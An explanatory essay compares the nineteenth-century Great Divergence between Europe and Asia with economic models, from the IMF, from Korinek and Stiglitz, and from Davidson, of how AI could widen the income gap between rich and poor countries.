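# The Great Divergence as a precedent for AI widening the gap between rich and poor countries

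## What was the Great Divergence, and what caused it?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the large and lasting income gap that opened, mostly in the nineteenth century, between Asia and the industrialising countries of the West. Kenneth Pomeranz, an American historian of China, made the term standard with his book *The Great Divergence* (2000). Economists, the United Nations and the White House now ask whether artificial intelligence could open a second, similar gap. How useful the comparison is depends on what happened the first time, which historians still dispute.

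Economists usually measure the gap by GDP per capita, a country's yearly output divided by its population. The figures below come from the 2020 edition of the Maddison Project, a database that continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison (a 2023 edition extends the series to 2022). They are in 2011 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and differences in the cost of living, and are rounded to the nearest hundred.

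| Country | 1700 | 1800 | 1913 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,400 | 3,300 | 8,200 | 38,100 |
| Netherlands | 3,400 | 4,200 | 6,500 | 47,500 |
| Japan | 1,100 | 1,300 | 2,400 | 38,700 |
| China | 1,500 | 900 | 1,000 | 13,100 |
| India | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 6,800 |

Between 1700 and 1800 British income rose by almost two-fifths while Chinese income fell by about as much. After 1800 Chinese income barely moved, so British growth accounts for nearly all of the widening from then on. Maddison's own 2007 estimates, in 1990 dollars, cover 1820 and 1950, which the table leaves out. Between those dates, average income rose from 1,706 to 6,939 in Britain, from 1,838 to 5,996 in the Netherlands, from 669 to 1,921 in Japan and from 533 to 619 in India, but fell from 600 to 448 in China. Average British income went from about three times the Chinese level to about fifteen times, though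 fifteen is probably too high because later work by the economist Harry Wu raises the Chinese level in the 1950s. Worldwide, *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) puts the richest countries at about five times the income of the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times in 1950.

Nobody recorded GDP in 1700, so historians estimate it. According to the 2023 notes reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) describes a common method for European countries with thin records. Historians estimate food consumption per head from wages and food prices, assuming that people responded to prices and income as they did in later poor economies, and multiply by population to get farm output. They then use the share of people living in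 towns as an estimate of the non-farm share of the economy. If farm output is worth 80 and the non-farm share is 20 per cent, total output is 80 / (1 − 0.2), or 100. Bolt and van Zanden grade the results from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (proxies only). For 1870, Western Europe gets a 2, East Asia a 3 and South Asia a 4, so the early Indian figures are the least reliable.

### Pomeranz's argument

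Pomeranz began by comparing England with the Yangzi Delta, the richest region of Qing China, around present-day Shanghai, instead of with China as a whole. An average taken over a whole empire will look poor beside the richest part of another continent, and the difference in size was large: in 1700 China had about 138 million people and the Netherlands 1.9 million. The Delta had some 20 million people in 1600, about as many as France.

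He mostly left wages aside and compared how people lived, using calories eaten, life expectancy, birth rates, and purchases of cloth and sugar. He also used grain prices to check whether Chinese markets worked, since prices that move together across regions are a sign that merchants can ship goods freely between them. He found the two regions roughly level on these indicators until about 1800, and no obvious defect in Chinese markets or property rights that would have doomed the Delta to fall behind.

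Pomeranz argues that both regions were also running short of land. Food, fibre, firewood and building timber all compete for land in an economy without fossil fuel. The Delta traded cloth for rice and timber from the Chinese interior. As the interior's population grew and its peasants began making their own cloth, they had less rice and timber to sell and less need to buy cloth. England had no hinterland in Europe large enough to relieve its shortage for long, and Pomeranz would have expected its growth to slow in much the same way.

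He credited two windfalls with preventing a slowdown. The first was English coal, which lay close to navigable water and skilled craftsmen. The coal mines flooded, so even a crude and wasteful steam engine was useful for pumping them out, since fuel at the mine cost almost nothing. China's large deposits lay in the northwest, far from the Delta, in dry mines where the danger was fire and explosion and a pump was little help. The second windfall was the Americas, where slave plantations grew sugar and cotton on land that Britain did not have. Because the plantations specialised in export crops, they continued to need British manufactures, whereas the Chinese interior had gradually become self-sufficient.

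Pomeranz measured the relief in "ghost acreage", a term he borrowed from the food scientist Georg Borgström for the land a country would have needed at home to produce what it got from elsewhere. Replacing the calories in the sugar that Britons ate around 1800 would have taken at least 1.3 million acres of English farmland. Replacing the American cotton imported in 1830 with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, and replacing the coal burned around 1815 with firewood would have taken about 15 million acres of woodland. Britain then had roughly 17 million acres of arable land.

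These figures depend on which substitutes are assumed. Pomeranz estimated that about half a million acres of hemp could have replaced the 1830 cotton. He reasonably set that option aside because hemp made poor cloth and needed a great deal of labour and manure, but the largest number in the calculation still depends on choosing wool rather than a plant fibre as the substitute. The coal figure is more reliable, since wood was the only other fuel available in quantity.

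### When the gap opened

Pomeranz preferred evidence on consumption to evidence on wages. Robert Allen, Jean-Pascal Bassino, Debin Ma, Christine Moll-Murata and Jan Luiten van Zanden examined wages in a 2011 article on Chinese living standards. They collected data on the pay of unskilled labourers in Beijing, Canton and Suzhou from 1738 onwards, then calculated how many times over a year's pay would cover a family's bare subsistence: the cheapest local grain, a little oil, cloth and fuel. By this measure, workers in the Chinese cities were about as well off as those in the poorer parts of Europe, but far worse off than those in London and Amsterdam, a gap that already existed in the eighteenth century.

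Pomeranz and his defenders answer that wage labourers are the wrong group to compare. They were a large part of the workforce in England but a small minority near the bottom of rural society in the Delta, where the typical family farmed as owners or secure tenants and earned considerably more than a hired hand. This objection weakens the evidence for the size of the gap that Allen and his co-authors found. It weakens the evidence for the trend less, because the Delta could have stayed level with England as the wage gap widened only if tenants' advantage over labourers had kept growing.

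National accounts avoid the problem by covering everyone's output. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018), Broadberry, Guan and Li built a series for China by decade, starting in 980. They began with a breakdown of the economy in 1840, when farming made up about two-thirds of it, and projected each sector back using records of physical volume such as cultivated land. The economic historian Peter Solar noticed that their method made government 35 per cent of the economy in the early fifteenth century, an absurd share for a pre-industrial state. In a 2021 restatement under the same title, Broadberry, Guan and Li conceded the error and cut the peak to 8.6 per cent. The correction lowered estimated Chinese income by about 14 per cent on average under the Ming dynasty, but by only about 2 per cent under the Qing, when the divergence took place.

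In the revised series, China's population tripled between 1700 and 1840 while output rose by about three-quarters, so GDP per capita fell by some 42 per cent. The area of cultivated land did not keep up with population growth. Bolt and van Zanden note that a separate team of researchers found a very similar path, with GDP per capita falling by about a third over the eighteenth century alone.

These estimates are for China as a whole, but Pomeranz's claim was about the Delta. In 2012 Li Bozhong and van Zanden compared part of the Delta with the Netherlands in the 1820s, sector by sector. Dutch GDP per capita was almost twice as high. Farm productivity was about equal, as Pomeranz would have predicted, and the Dutch lead came from industry and services. The comparison also put the Delta about 75 per cent above the Chinese average, and Broadberry and colleagues assume that China's richest region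 was always that far above the national average. In 1700 China's GDP per capita was 55 per cent of the European leader's, so on this assumption the richest region was at about 96 per cent, close to parity. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the same calculation puts the region behind the European leader.

So the estimate of parity in 1700 depends on a ratio measured more than a century later. Zhai has since reconstructed the Delta's output directly from local gazetteers, with broadly similar results. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that Britain overtook the Delta at the very end of the seventeenth century. They also explain why the Delta was doing so well just before then. The wars that brought down the Ming dynasty had killed or scattered much of the population, leaving the survivors with more land each. Some of the parity that Pomeranz saw was therefore a result of this population loss,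 which raised incomes much as the Black Death had in England.

Pomeranz has since revised his position, and Broadberry and Zhai cite his writings of 2011 and 2017 as accepting a start in the eighteenth century. Jack Goldstone, a fellow member of the California School, has held out longer. In a 2021 review of the evidence, he argued that growth in England and Holland before about 1780 only brought them to levels that the best parts of Italy and China had reached centuries earlier, and that nothing that could be called "great" had yet happened. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Broadberry and his co-authors date the divergence from when Europe permanently overtook China, while Goldstone dates it from when Europe exceeded all earlier levels. Neither date supports the older view that Europe had been pulling ahead since 1500 or even 1300.

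### Why it opened

The earlier date affects which causes are plausible. American cotton reached Britain in quantity only in the late eighteenth century, so it cannot explain a gap that began to open around 1700. Coal might explain it, since Londoners had been burning coal for generations by then.

Peer Vries, a historian of the global economy, questioned whether coal and colonies were really crucial in a 2001 review. His general objection was that many societies have had coal, so historians need to explain why Britons built the engines, canals and firms to exploit theirs. He looked for the answer in British institutions and a sustained habit of innovation. He also complained that Pomeranz tended to let Britain stand for Europe and China for Asia.

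Broadberry and Zhai have tried to measure how much innovation contributed. They estimate how much of the growth in income per head came from more capital, land and education per person, and attribute the rest to growth in total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces from given amounts of labour and capital (and, in their version, land and schooling). Productivity growth in this sense accounts for almost all of the growth in British GDP per capita from the 1690s to the 1830s. In the Delta, it was negative over the whole period from 1400 to the 1850s.

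The method cannot show whether Vries is right, although the result seems to support him. The British calculation counts only land cultivated in Britain as land, not Caribbean plantations or coal deposits, so whatever those added to output is included in the remainder, along with the steam engine's contribution. Broadberry and Zhai also define innovation to include new markets and new sources of raw materials, so Pomeranz could accept their figures and keep his thesis.

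Other critics think Pomeranz misinterpreted the evidence on farming. In a 2002 review, Philip Huang compared the average English farm, at about 125 acres, with the average Delta farm, at little more than one. Delta families got more out of each plot by switching from rice to silk and cotton and having women and children spin and weave, but the extra hours brought in less and less. Huang calls this "involution", meaning that total output grows while output per day of work falls. Pomeranz replied that Huang had underestimated earnings from textile work. He estimated that a woman who both spun and wove earned about as much as a male farm labourer. Neither has settled the matter, because the evidence on household earnings is thin.

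In the same year, Robert Brenner and Christopher Isett offered a reason for the difference. English tenants held their farms on commercial leases and had to outbid rivals to keep them, so they specialised, cut costs and took over their neighbours' land. Chinese peasants had secure possession of their land, so they could feed themselves first, sell what was left, and divide the holding among their sons. This made sense for each family, but it kept farms shrinking. English farming therefore released workers for industry, while farming in the Delta absorbed them. If this is right, the two regions were already developing differently when their incomes were still equal, and equal incomes in 1700 are weaker evidence of equal prospects than Pomeranz supposed. The argument fits Li and van Zanden's finding that the Dutch lead lay outside farming, but it fits less well with their finding that farm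 productivity was still about equal in the 1820s.

Prasannan Parthasarathi, a historian of India, disputed that Britain was short of wood. A shortage should have made charcoal more expensive, but British charcoal prices stayed fairly steady. He instead emphasised new techniques in spinning and metalworking. (Allen traces such machines to high British wages, which made saving labour profitable.) Steady prices are good evidence that no fuel crisis pushed ironmasters towards coal in the eighteenth century. They are weak evidence about whether Britain could have run the economy of 1830 on wood, because nobody was trying to buy that much charcoal. Pomeranz's argument still stands as a claim about how far growth could go, but it is much weaker as an explanation of what started it.

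The two camps now agree on much. Both compare northwest Europe with the Yangzi Delta, and accept that the rest of Europe was not growing either for much of the early modern period. Incomes in the two regions were close until late in the seventeenth century, the gap was plain by the 1820s, and industrialisation then made it many times larger than any earlier one. Pomeranz never denied that Britons invented things, nor does Vries deny that coal was useful, but they disagree about whether British inventiveness would have faded, as earlier spurts of growth had, if Britain had been confined to its own land and timber.

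### The partial reversal since 1950

When a poor country grows faster than rich ones and the gap narrows, economists call it catch-up growth, or convergence. Japan did this first. Its GDP per capita was 28 per cent of Britain's in 1950, 95 per cent in 1973 and slightly above it in 2018. South Korea's GDP per capita rose from 11 per cent of Britain's in 1960 to the same level as Britain's in 2018.

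The two largest countries, China and India, started catching up with Britain much later. China was at 8 per cent of the British level in both 1960 and 1973, then rose to 14 per cent by 1995 and 34 per cent by 2018, on growth estimates that are generally lower than the official Chinese ones. India fell from 9 per cent in 1960 to 7 per cent in 1973, then rose to 8 per cent by 1995 and 18 per cent by 2018. Bolt and colleagues point out that because so many people live in these two countries, their growth was enough to start reducing global income inequality.

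Much of Africa took no part in this. By Maddison's estimates, African income per head fell from 42 per cent of the world average in 1950 to 23 per cent in 2008. The gap between the poorest and richest countries is as wide as ever. Our World in Data puts average income below 1,000 dollars a year in the poorest countries and at more than fifty times that in rich ones. Even after four decades of some of the fastest growth on record, China was further behind Britain in 2018 than in 1700, when its income per head was about 64 per cent of Britain's.

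## How does the IMF paper derive a wider gap from better machines?

GDP per capita in the United States is about fifteen times that of low-income countries, roughly the ratio Maddison estimated between Britain and China in 1950. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), all five then economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), start from a gap of this size and ask how better machines would change it. They conclude that it would widen even if rich and poor countries got the machines at the same time and on the same terms. Alonso and colleagues (2022) later published a version with the same conclusions in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*. The working paper borrows the historians' term for its title but cites no work on the historical divergence.

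### The model

The model has a rich region and a poor region. Both make the same good from labour (L), ordinary capital such as buildings (K) and robots (Z), where "robots" means any capital that does the work of labour, AI software included. Output (Y) is

Y = A × K^0.35 × X^0.65

X = [e^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) × (b × Z)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X is the combined work of people and robots, b is the productivity of a robot, and e sets the weight of labour in X. The exponents mean that ordinary capital always earns 35 per cent of income, while labour and robots share the other 65. A is total factor productivity, the only thing that differs between the regions, and it represents differences in institutions and similar factors.

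The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with robots when their relative cost changes. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of robots, firms use about σ per cent more robots per worker. When σ is 1, spending on robots stays in fixed proportion to the wage bill, and when σ is above 1, that proportion increases as wages rise relative to the cost of robots.

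Investors can lend across the border, so a robot costs the same to rent in both regions and only wages differ. This gives the rule at the centre of the paper:

(robots per worker, rich) / (robots per worker, poor) = (wage, rich / wage, poor)^σ

High productivity raises wages, and high wages make robots worth buying. To quantify this, Alonso and colleagues set the income gap at 15 and robots' share of income in the rich region at 4 per cent. They then double b in both regions and compare steady states, the long-run positions of the two economies after investment has fully adjusted.

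### A worked example

The long-run result follows from these equations. In a steady state, households' patience fixes the interest rate at about 4 per cent a year. With 5 per cent depreciation, a robot must earn about 9 per cent of its price each year, both before and after the improvement. Firms break even, and neither total factor productivity nor the cost of ordinary capital has changed, so the cost of a unit of X cannot change either. Since robot work is now cheaper, wages and the robots' share must both rise.

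Let s be robots' share of what firms spend on X. In the rich region s = 0.04/0.65, or about 0.062. Doubling robot productivity raises it to

s' = s × 2^(σ−1)

and multiplies income by

[(1 − s) / (1 − s')]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 3, robots' share in the rich region quadruples to 0.246 and income there rises by 38.9 per cent, which matches the paper's "about 39 percent". In the poor region, wages are about 14.1 times lower and robots' share starts at about 0.00033. That share also quadruples, but it remains so small that income rises by only 0.15 per cent.

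| σ | Robots per worker at the start, rich relative to poor | Income gain, rich | Income gain, poor | Income gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 times | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15.0 |
| 1.65 | 80 times | 10.1% | 1.7% | 16.2 |
| 2 | 200 times | 14.5% | 0.9% | 17.0 |
| 3 | 2,800 times | 38.9% | 0.15% | 20.8 |

In this version, nobody becomes poorer in the long run, and the gap widens once. A poor country that grew one percentage point a year faster than the rich region would bring the gap back from 20.8 to 15 in about 33 years. Middle-income countries would not do much better than poor ones. A country with a third of the rich region's income, about where China stood relative to Britain in 2018, would gain 3.8 per cent at σ = 3, and its gap with the rich region would widen from 3 to 4.

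The rich region also becomes more unequal. At σ = 3 its wages rise by about 12 per cent, but labour's share of income drops from 61 to 49 per cent because the owners of robots gain more.

The choice to double robot productivity matters as much as the choice of σ. At σ = 3, the rich region's s' reaches 1 once robots are about four times as productive as at the start, and the formula then has no finite answer. At that point robots produce enough to cover their own cost however few workers there are, so the region can keep growing just by building more of them. The poor region, taken by itself, would need roughly a 55-fold improvement to reach the same point.

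### Capital flows and export prices

Comparing steady states leaves out the years of adjustment, when the poor region can become worse off in absolute terms. Alonso and colleagues let robot productivity double in four equal steps. Investors then want to invest in robots, and in the buildings and equipment used with them, mostly in the rich region, where robots already matter more. Interest rates rise, and savers in the poor region lend abroad instead of investing at home. At σ = 3, the poor region's capital stock shrinks for a long time and its GDP falls in the short run. Wages fall at first in both regions, but they fall further in the poor one and take longer to recover.

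In return for its lending, the poor region ends up owning claims on the rich region's robots, and the interest eventually lets it consume more than it produces. A ban on lending abroad would protect its GDP but forfeit nearly all of that extra consumption. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on who holds the foreign assets, which the model leaves out because each region in it is a single household that owns everything. In a real poor country, the savers with money abroad and the workers whose wages fall would mostly be different people.

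The model also assumes that the two regions have equal workforces, which makes the poor region a very small lender compared with the rich one. Low-income countries have larger populations than this assumption implies, so the model probably overstates how much capital they would lose relative to their size.

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, and a fall in them can do permanent damage. To include them, Alonso and colleagues divide workers into skilled and unskilled and add a second traded good, so that one good relies more on skilled labour than the other. People with more than a secondary education make up 30 per cent of the workforce in the rich region and 2 per cent in the poor one, so the poor region produces only the good that relies more on unskilled labour. Robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more valuable.

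When robots improve, unskilled wages fall, and so does the price of the poor region's only product, which makes investment there less attractive. The rich region has enough robots to expand its output of that good despite the lower price, while the poor region cuts back. If σ is high enough, the poor region's GDP ends up permanently lower than if robots had never improved.

This result depends on the assumption that robots replace unskilled workers. Alonso and colleagues note that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the relative price of the poor region's good would rise. The assumption was reasonable for factory robots but is much less so for generative AI, which can do a good deal of office and professional work.

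Dividing workers by skill also weakens the paper's main result. In a version with one good and two kinds of worker, the rich region gains about 23 per cent at σ = 3 instead of 39 per cent. The gain is smaller because robots can replace only part of the workforce, and the skilled workers they depend on are in fixed supply and become more expensive.

### How well the assumptions hold

Alonso and colleagues inferred σ from data on industrial robots, without formally estimating it. In the manufacturing sectors of 43 countries in 2010, a country with wages 10 per cent higher had about 17 per cent more robots per worker, which implies a σ of about 1.65. When they compared changes over time, with data ending in 2016, they got about 3, but only after leaving out Greece, Iran and Argentina, where real wages had fallen sharply. With those three included, the figure is barely above 1, and at that value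 the model produces almost no divergence.

They had sensible reasons to exclude the three countries, since Iran was under sanctions and the other two were in severe economic crises. But the estimate drops from 3 to about 1 when those countries are included, so it only weakly supports the top of the range. The cross-country comparison has a different problem. Rich countries have more car factories and engineers as well as higher wages, and any of these could explain their use of robots.

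Alonso and colleagues also cite American evidence on computers and communications equipment, which are closer to AI than welding robots are. Eden and Gaggl found that the elasticity of substitution between this equipment and labour rose from 2.5 to 3.3 after the late 1990s, and Berg, Buffie and Zanna put it at 2.1 for unskilled labour. All of this evidence suggests that σ is above 1 and that the gap would therefore widen, but it doesn't establish whether a gap of 15 would become 16 or 21.

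Low wages need not keep robots out of a country for long. In the same data, middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 per cent in 2010 to almost 24 per cent in 2016, largely because of China. This is compatible with the model, in which a country's wages and robot use also rise if its productivity is rising for other reasons.

The model's assumptions about access to the technology favour poor countries. Both regions get equally good robots at the same time, and no supplier earns a monopoly profit. If a few companies in rich countries charged high markups, the gap would probably widen further. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that research could narrow or widen the gap. Discoveries made in rich countries may raise productivity in poor ones, but high wages also encourage inventors to concentrate on replacing unskilled labour.

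The model leaves out learning by doing, the skill that firms and workers gain from producing things. In it, when low-skill production moves to the rich region, the poor region loses output but not the experience that would have helped it grow later. The model therefore probably understates the harm, and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz give far more weight to the loss of that route to development. The model also assumes that workers cannot move between regions. Alonso and colleagues concede that the regions would diverge less if unskilled workers could migrate to where wages are fourteen times higher.

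The IMF paper also describes a possibility that could reverse the result but isn't included in its equations. Poor countries might "leap-frog" stages of development, for instance by using mobile phones and cloud computing in place of expensive infrastructure, or by selling services through global supply chains.

Alonso and colleagues advise poor countries to raise productivity and invest in education, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020) repeats this advice for general readers. In their model, higher productivity raises wages and therefore robot use, so a country that improves its institutions or schools gains more from AI than it otherwise would. They stress that this is urgent for Africa, which they expect to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030. But poor countries have been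 trying to raise productivity and schooling for decades, and Alonso and colleagues admit in the working paper that this is "easier said than done". Taxes and transfers could compensate the losers within a country, but they think redistribution on that scale between countries is much less plausible.

### High wages and the spinning jenny

Robert Allen draws a similar link between wages and machines in the Industrial Revolution, arguing that Britain mechanised first because its labour was unusually expensive relative to capital. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) applies this argument to the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that James Hargreaves developed in Lancashire in the 1760s, which let one woman spin many cotton threads at once.

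A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel rarely cost more than one shilling. Buying a jenny took 134 days' full-time pay for an English spinner and 311 days' for a French one. Allen assumed that the jenny tripled hourly output and lasted ten years, and that the typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time. On those assumptions, a jenny returned 38 per cent a year in England, 2.5 per cent in France and minus 5.2 per cent in India, when other investments yielded about 15 per cent. The Indian figure is conjectural, because Allen had no Indian price for a jenny and had to infer women's wages from men's.

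Actual use of the spinning jenny fits the pattern. Britain reportedly had about 20,000 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, even though the French government had promoted the machine. Nearly all of the French jennies were in state-aided factories.

Allen also explains where the machine came from, which the IMF paper does not. Spending years developing a jenny made sense only where people would want to use it, so it made sense to invent one in Britain. British firms then improved the design until they could undersell hand spinners everywhere. In the mid-eighteenth century, Bengal produced about 85 million pounds of cotton cloth a year by hand, while Britain and France each spun only a few million pounds of yarn. The later shift of production to Britain resembles the two-good version of the IMF model, in which the high-wage region takes over some of the low-wage region's work.

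Historians have challenged both Allen's calculations and his wage figures. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, pointed out that he had assumed each spinner would produce no more yarn with the jenny than before, so she would use this costly machine for only 33 days a year. If she kept working 100 days and sold the extra yarn, the return rose to 139 per cent in England and 54 per cent in France, making the jenny profitable in both countries. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepted that this assumption was more realistic. He reworked the calculation to include related tasks, such as carding the cotton and reeling the yarn, and again found that the jenny was profitable only in England.

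In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider used account books, workhouse records and similar sources to find out what spinners earned. Most made 3 or 4 pence a day, and their pay did not rise much before the jenny appeared. Allen's original calculation used 6¼ pence for a full day's work. At 3½ pence, his formula gives an English return of about 12 per cent, too low to justify buying a jenny.

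Allen replied that the records do not show how many hours the women worked. He estimated a full-time wage of 8 pence for most of the eighteenth century, so someone working 40 per cent of the time would have earned 3.2 pence, close to what Humphries and Schneider found. He added that many of their spinners were in schools or on poor relief and so were slower than average.

In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider responded with over 1,700 further observations and an argument that does not depend on hours worked. Merchants paid by the pound of yarn, so a slow or part-time spinner cost them no more per pound than a fast one, and the rate per pound did not rise sharply around 1760. This is a strong objection to the claim that rising wages explain the timing of the invention, but a weaker one to Allen's comparison between countries, because the new evidence is all British.

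Judy Stephenson's criticism bears more directly on that comparison. In *Real contracts and mistaken wages* (2016), she studied the London building sites behind the standard wage series and found that workers received substantially less than the recorded rates. According to Allen's summary of her argument, those rates were what contractors charged their clients. In the Economic History Society's *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, she reckons that a 25 per cent reduction would put London labourers near the bottom of north-west Europe's advanced economies. Allen thinks her records justify a cut of at most 8 per cent for craftsmen and 17 per cent for labourers. He doubts that any cut is needed, because most building workers were on piece rates and earned more by working faster, possibly more than the standard series shows.

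Even the larger cut would matter more for England's lead over its European neighbours than for its lead over India, where wages were much lower still. The high-wage argument is therefore better supported as an explanation of why machines spread in Britain before Asia than of why Britain was ahead of France. Like the IMF model, which takes the initial difference in productivity as given, it can help to explain why an existing gap grew but not why the gap opened. Allen attributes Britain's high wages to an earlier trade boom, and by Broadberry and Zhai's dating Britain had overtaken the Yangzi Delta more than sixty years before Hargreaves built his machine.

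## Why do Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to undo catch-up growth?

In the simplest version of the IMF model, poor countries fall further behind but do not become poorer in the long run. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) fear that some could lose much of what they have gained over the past half-century. Many poor countries depend on cheap labour and natural resources for their export income, and AI may reduce demand for both, which would lower their export prices. They think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

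Korinek and Stiglitz call the undoing of catch-up growth a risk, not a forecast. But they do not consider it improbable that AI will replace workers on a large scale, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would deserve close study.

### How a better machine can make a country poorer

In their labour-saving model, the world makes consumption goods (Y) from capital (K) and raw labour (L):

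Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Capital includes the skills of educated workers, and α is capital's share of income. The poor country owns only labour. It turns each unit into one unit of simple manufactured goods, which it exports in exchange for consumption goods. Its terms of trade therefore equal its wage.

An innovation that lets machines take over some of the work raises α, capital's share of output. Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Output per worker rises about 7 per cent, from 2^0.3 = 1.231 to 2^0.4 = 1.320. The wage, which is labour's share of that output, falls about 8 per cent, from 0.7 × 1.231 = 0.862 to 0.6 × 1.320 = 0.792, while the return on each unit of capital rises by 43 per cent. Whether a country gains or loses therefore depends on how much capital its people own.

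| Capital owned per worker, relative to the world average | Change in the country's income |
|---|---|
| None | −8.1% |
| A quarter | −3.2% |
| Half | +0.9% |
| Equal | +7.2% |
| Double | +15.4% |

Wages fall only if output rises too little to offset the drop in labour's share. In this example that share drops by a seventh, so output has to rise by a sixth to keep wages level. Korinek and Stiglitz show that a small increase in α lowers wages when K/L lies between 1 and e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 4.2 at α = 0.30. Below 1, firms would not adopt the new method. Above the upper limit, the method raises output so much that workers gain too. The upper limit rises with α, to about 12 at α = 0.60, so later rounds of automation are more likely to lower wages than early ones. Nobody can check the condition against official statistics, because the lower limit of 1, where the old and new methods are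 equally productive, depends on the units in which the model measures capital.

The loss may also be temporary. Higher returns encourage people to build more capital, which pushes wages back up. If capital and labour are the only inputs, and the return on capital eventually settles at its old level, workers must end up better off than they began. In the example, the wage recovers once capital per worker has grown by 24 per cent, and it finishes about 17 per cent above its starting point. If capital per worker grew by 3 per cent a year, recovery would take about seven years. That is a long time for people living near subsistence, and another labour-saving invention could arrive in the meantime, but a seven-year setback would not end catch-up growth for good.

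In the model, workers lose permanently only if production also requires a third input that nobody can make more of, such as land. As capital accumulates, land becomes the bottleneck, and its owners can take all of the gains plus some of what workers used to earn. Skilled workers could likewise gain at the expense of unskilled ones. In the extreme case where machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the cost of a machine sets the wage, and all long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. Korinek and Stiglitz derive the conditions for these outcomes but do not estimate whether the world meets them.

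Their resource-saving model works in the same way. Skilled labour replaces natural resources, and unless the resource is extremely scarce, its price falls and the exporting country loses. They give the example of an oil exporter that imports its food. For such a country, the two dangers partly cancel out, because in the three-input version of the model, replacing workers with capital raises output, which raises the price of natural resources.

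### The route that East Asia took

Their argument about exports is less formal but harder to dismiss. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its comparative advantage was in growing rice. It chose industry instead, starting with simple goods that needed a lot of cheap labour and moving on to more complex ones. Export factories created jobs and brought in foreign currency and tax revenue, and firms and workers learned how to produce by running them. Korinek and Stiglitz regard this as the only development model that has succeeded on a large scale in the past fifty years.

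If machines make cheap labour less important, firms can move production back to rich countries, and countries that have not yet industrialised may never attract their first factories. Services offer a partial alternative. Tourism is safer than call centres and data labelling, which are also exposed because firms can often automate the work they outsource.

This argument holds even if wages do not fall, and more capital in the world would not necessarily fix the problem. A country whose first factories never open also loses the chance to learn by doing. Neither Korinek and Stiglitz's equations nor the IMF model includes this loss.

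### Superstar countries

Both models assume perfect competition, but Korinek and Stiglitz think this describes an AI economy poorly. An AI program costs a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve the whole world. Its users supply data that improve the product, which makes it harder for rivals to enter. Research also tends to cluster in a few places. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore expect a few firms to dominate, with the profits going to the "superstar countries" where those firms are based.

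Korinek and Stiglitz add that catching up used to be easier because governments in rich countries paid for much basic research and anyone could use the results. Private companies now hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, along with the data.

But high fixed costs and cheap copying do not guarantee large profits. If several firms have paid the fixed cost, competition can push the price down towards the cost of running the program, leaving customers with most of the benefit. The argument therefore depends on how quickly rivals can imitate the leader.

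Tom Davidson considers an extreme case of the superstar country in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI) that, together with robots, can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then invest its output in making more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and its growth would keep accelerating. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

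When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. Davidson instead uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world has 40. By the time the leader has grown twentyfold, it has 92 per cent.

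Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the rest could band together and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. But Britain started from a very small share and never came close to half, so its rise does not show that a country can exceed half.

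Davidson considers other objections. One is that no country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places. He replies that a leader could accept a temporary drop in output or separate from its partners gradually. Another is that members of a winning bloc might fear that a majority of them would later do the same to the rest, although a shared ideology or a single government could prevent this.

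Davidson finds the last objection, that technology spreads, much harder to answer. Followers can copy what leaders have to discover, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model using training techniques from American firms. AI would also be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI might instruct workers in German factories, and if several AI companies were competing for the business, the German firms could keep most of the gains. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending its export controls on chips.

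One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks he overestimates the difficulty of keeping secrets. The commenter argues that once AIs do the sensitive work, few humans will know anything worth leaking, and there will be no jobs for spies to take. Even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow the rest of the world. This argument is reasonable for secrets held in a data centre, but weaker for robots and other machines, which a buyer can take apart.

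A lead of this kind would eventually shrink as the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests the lead could become permanent if the leader first claimed most of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

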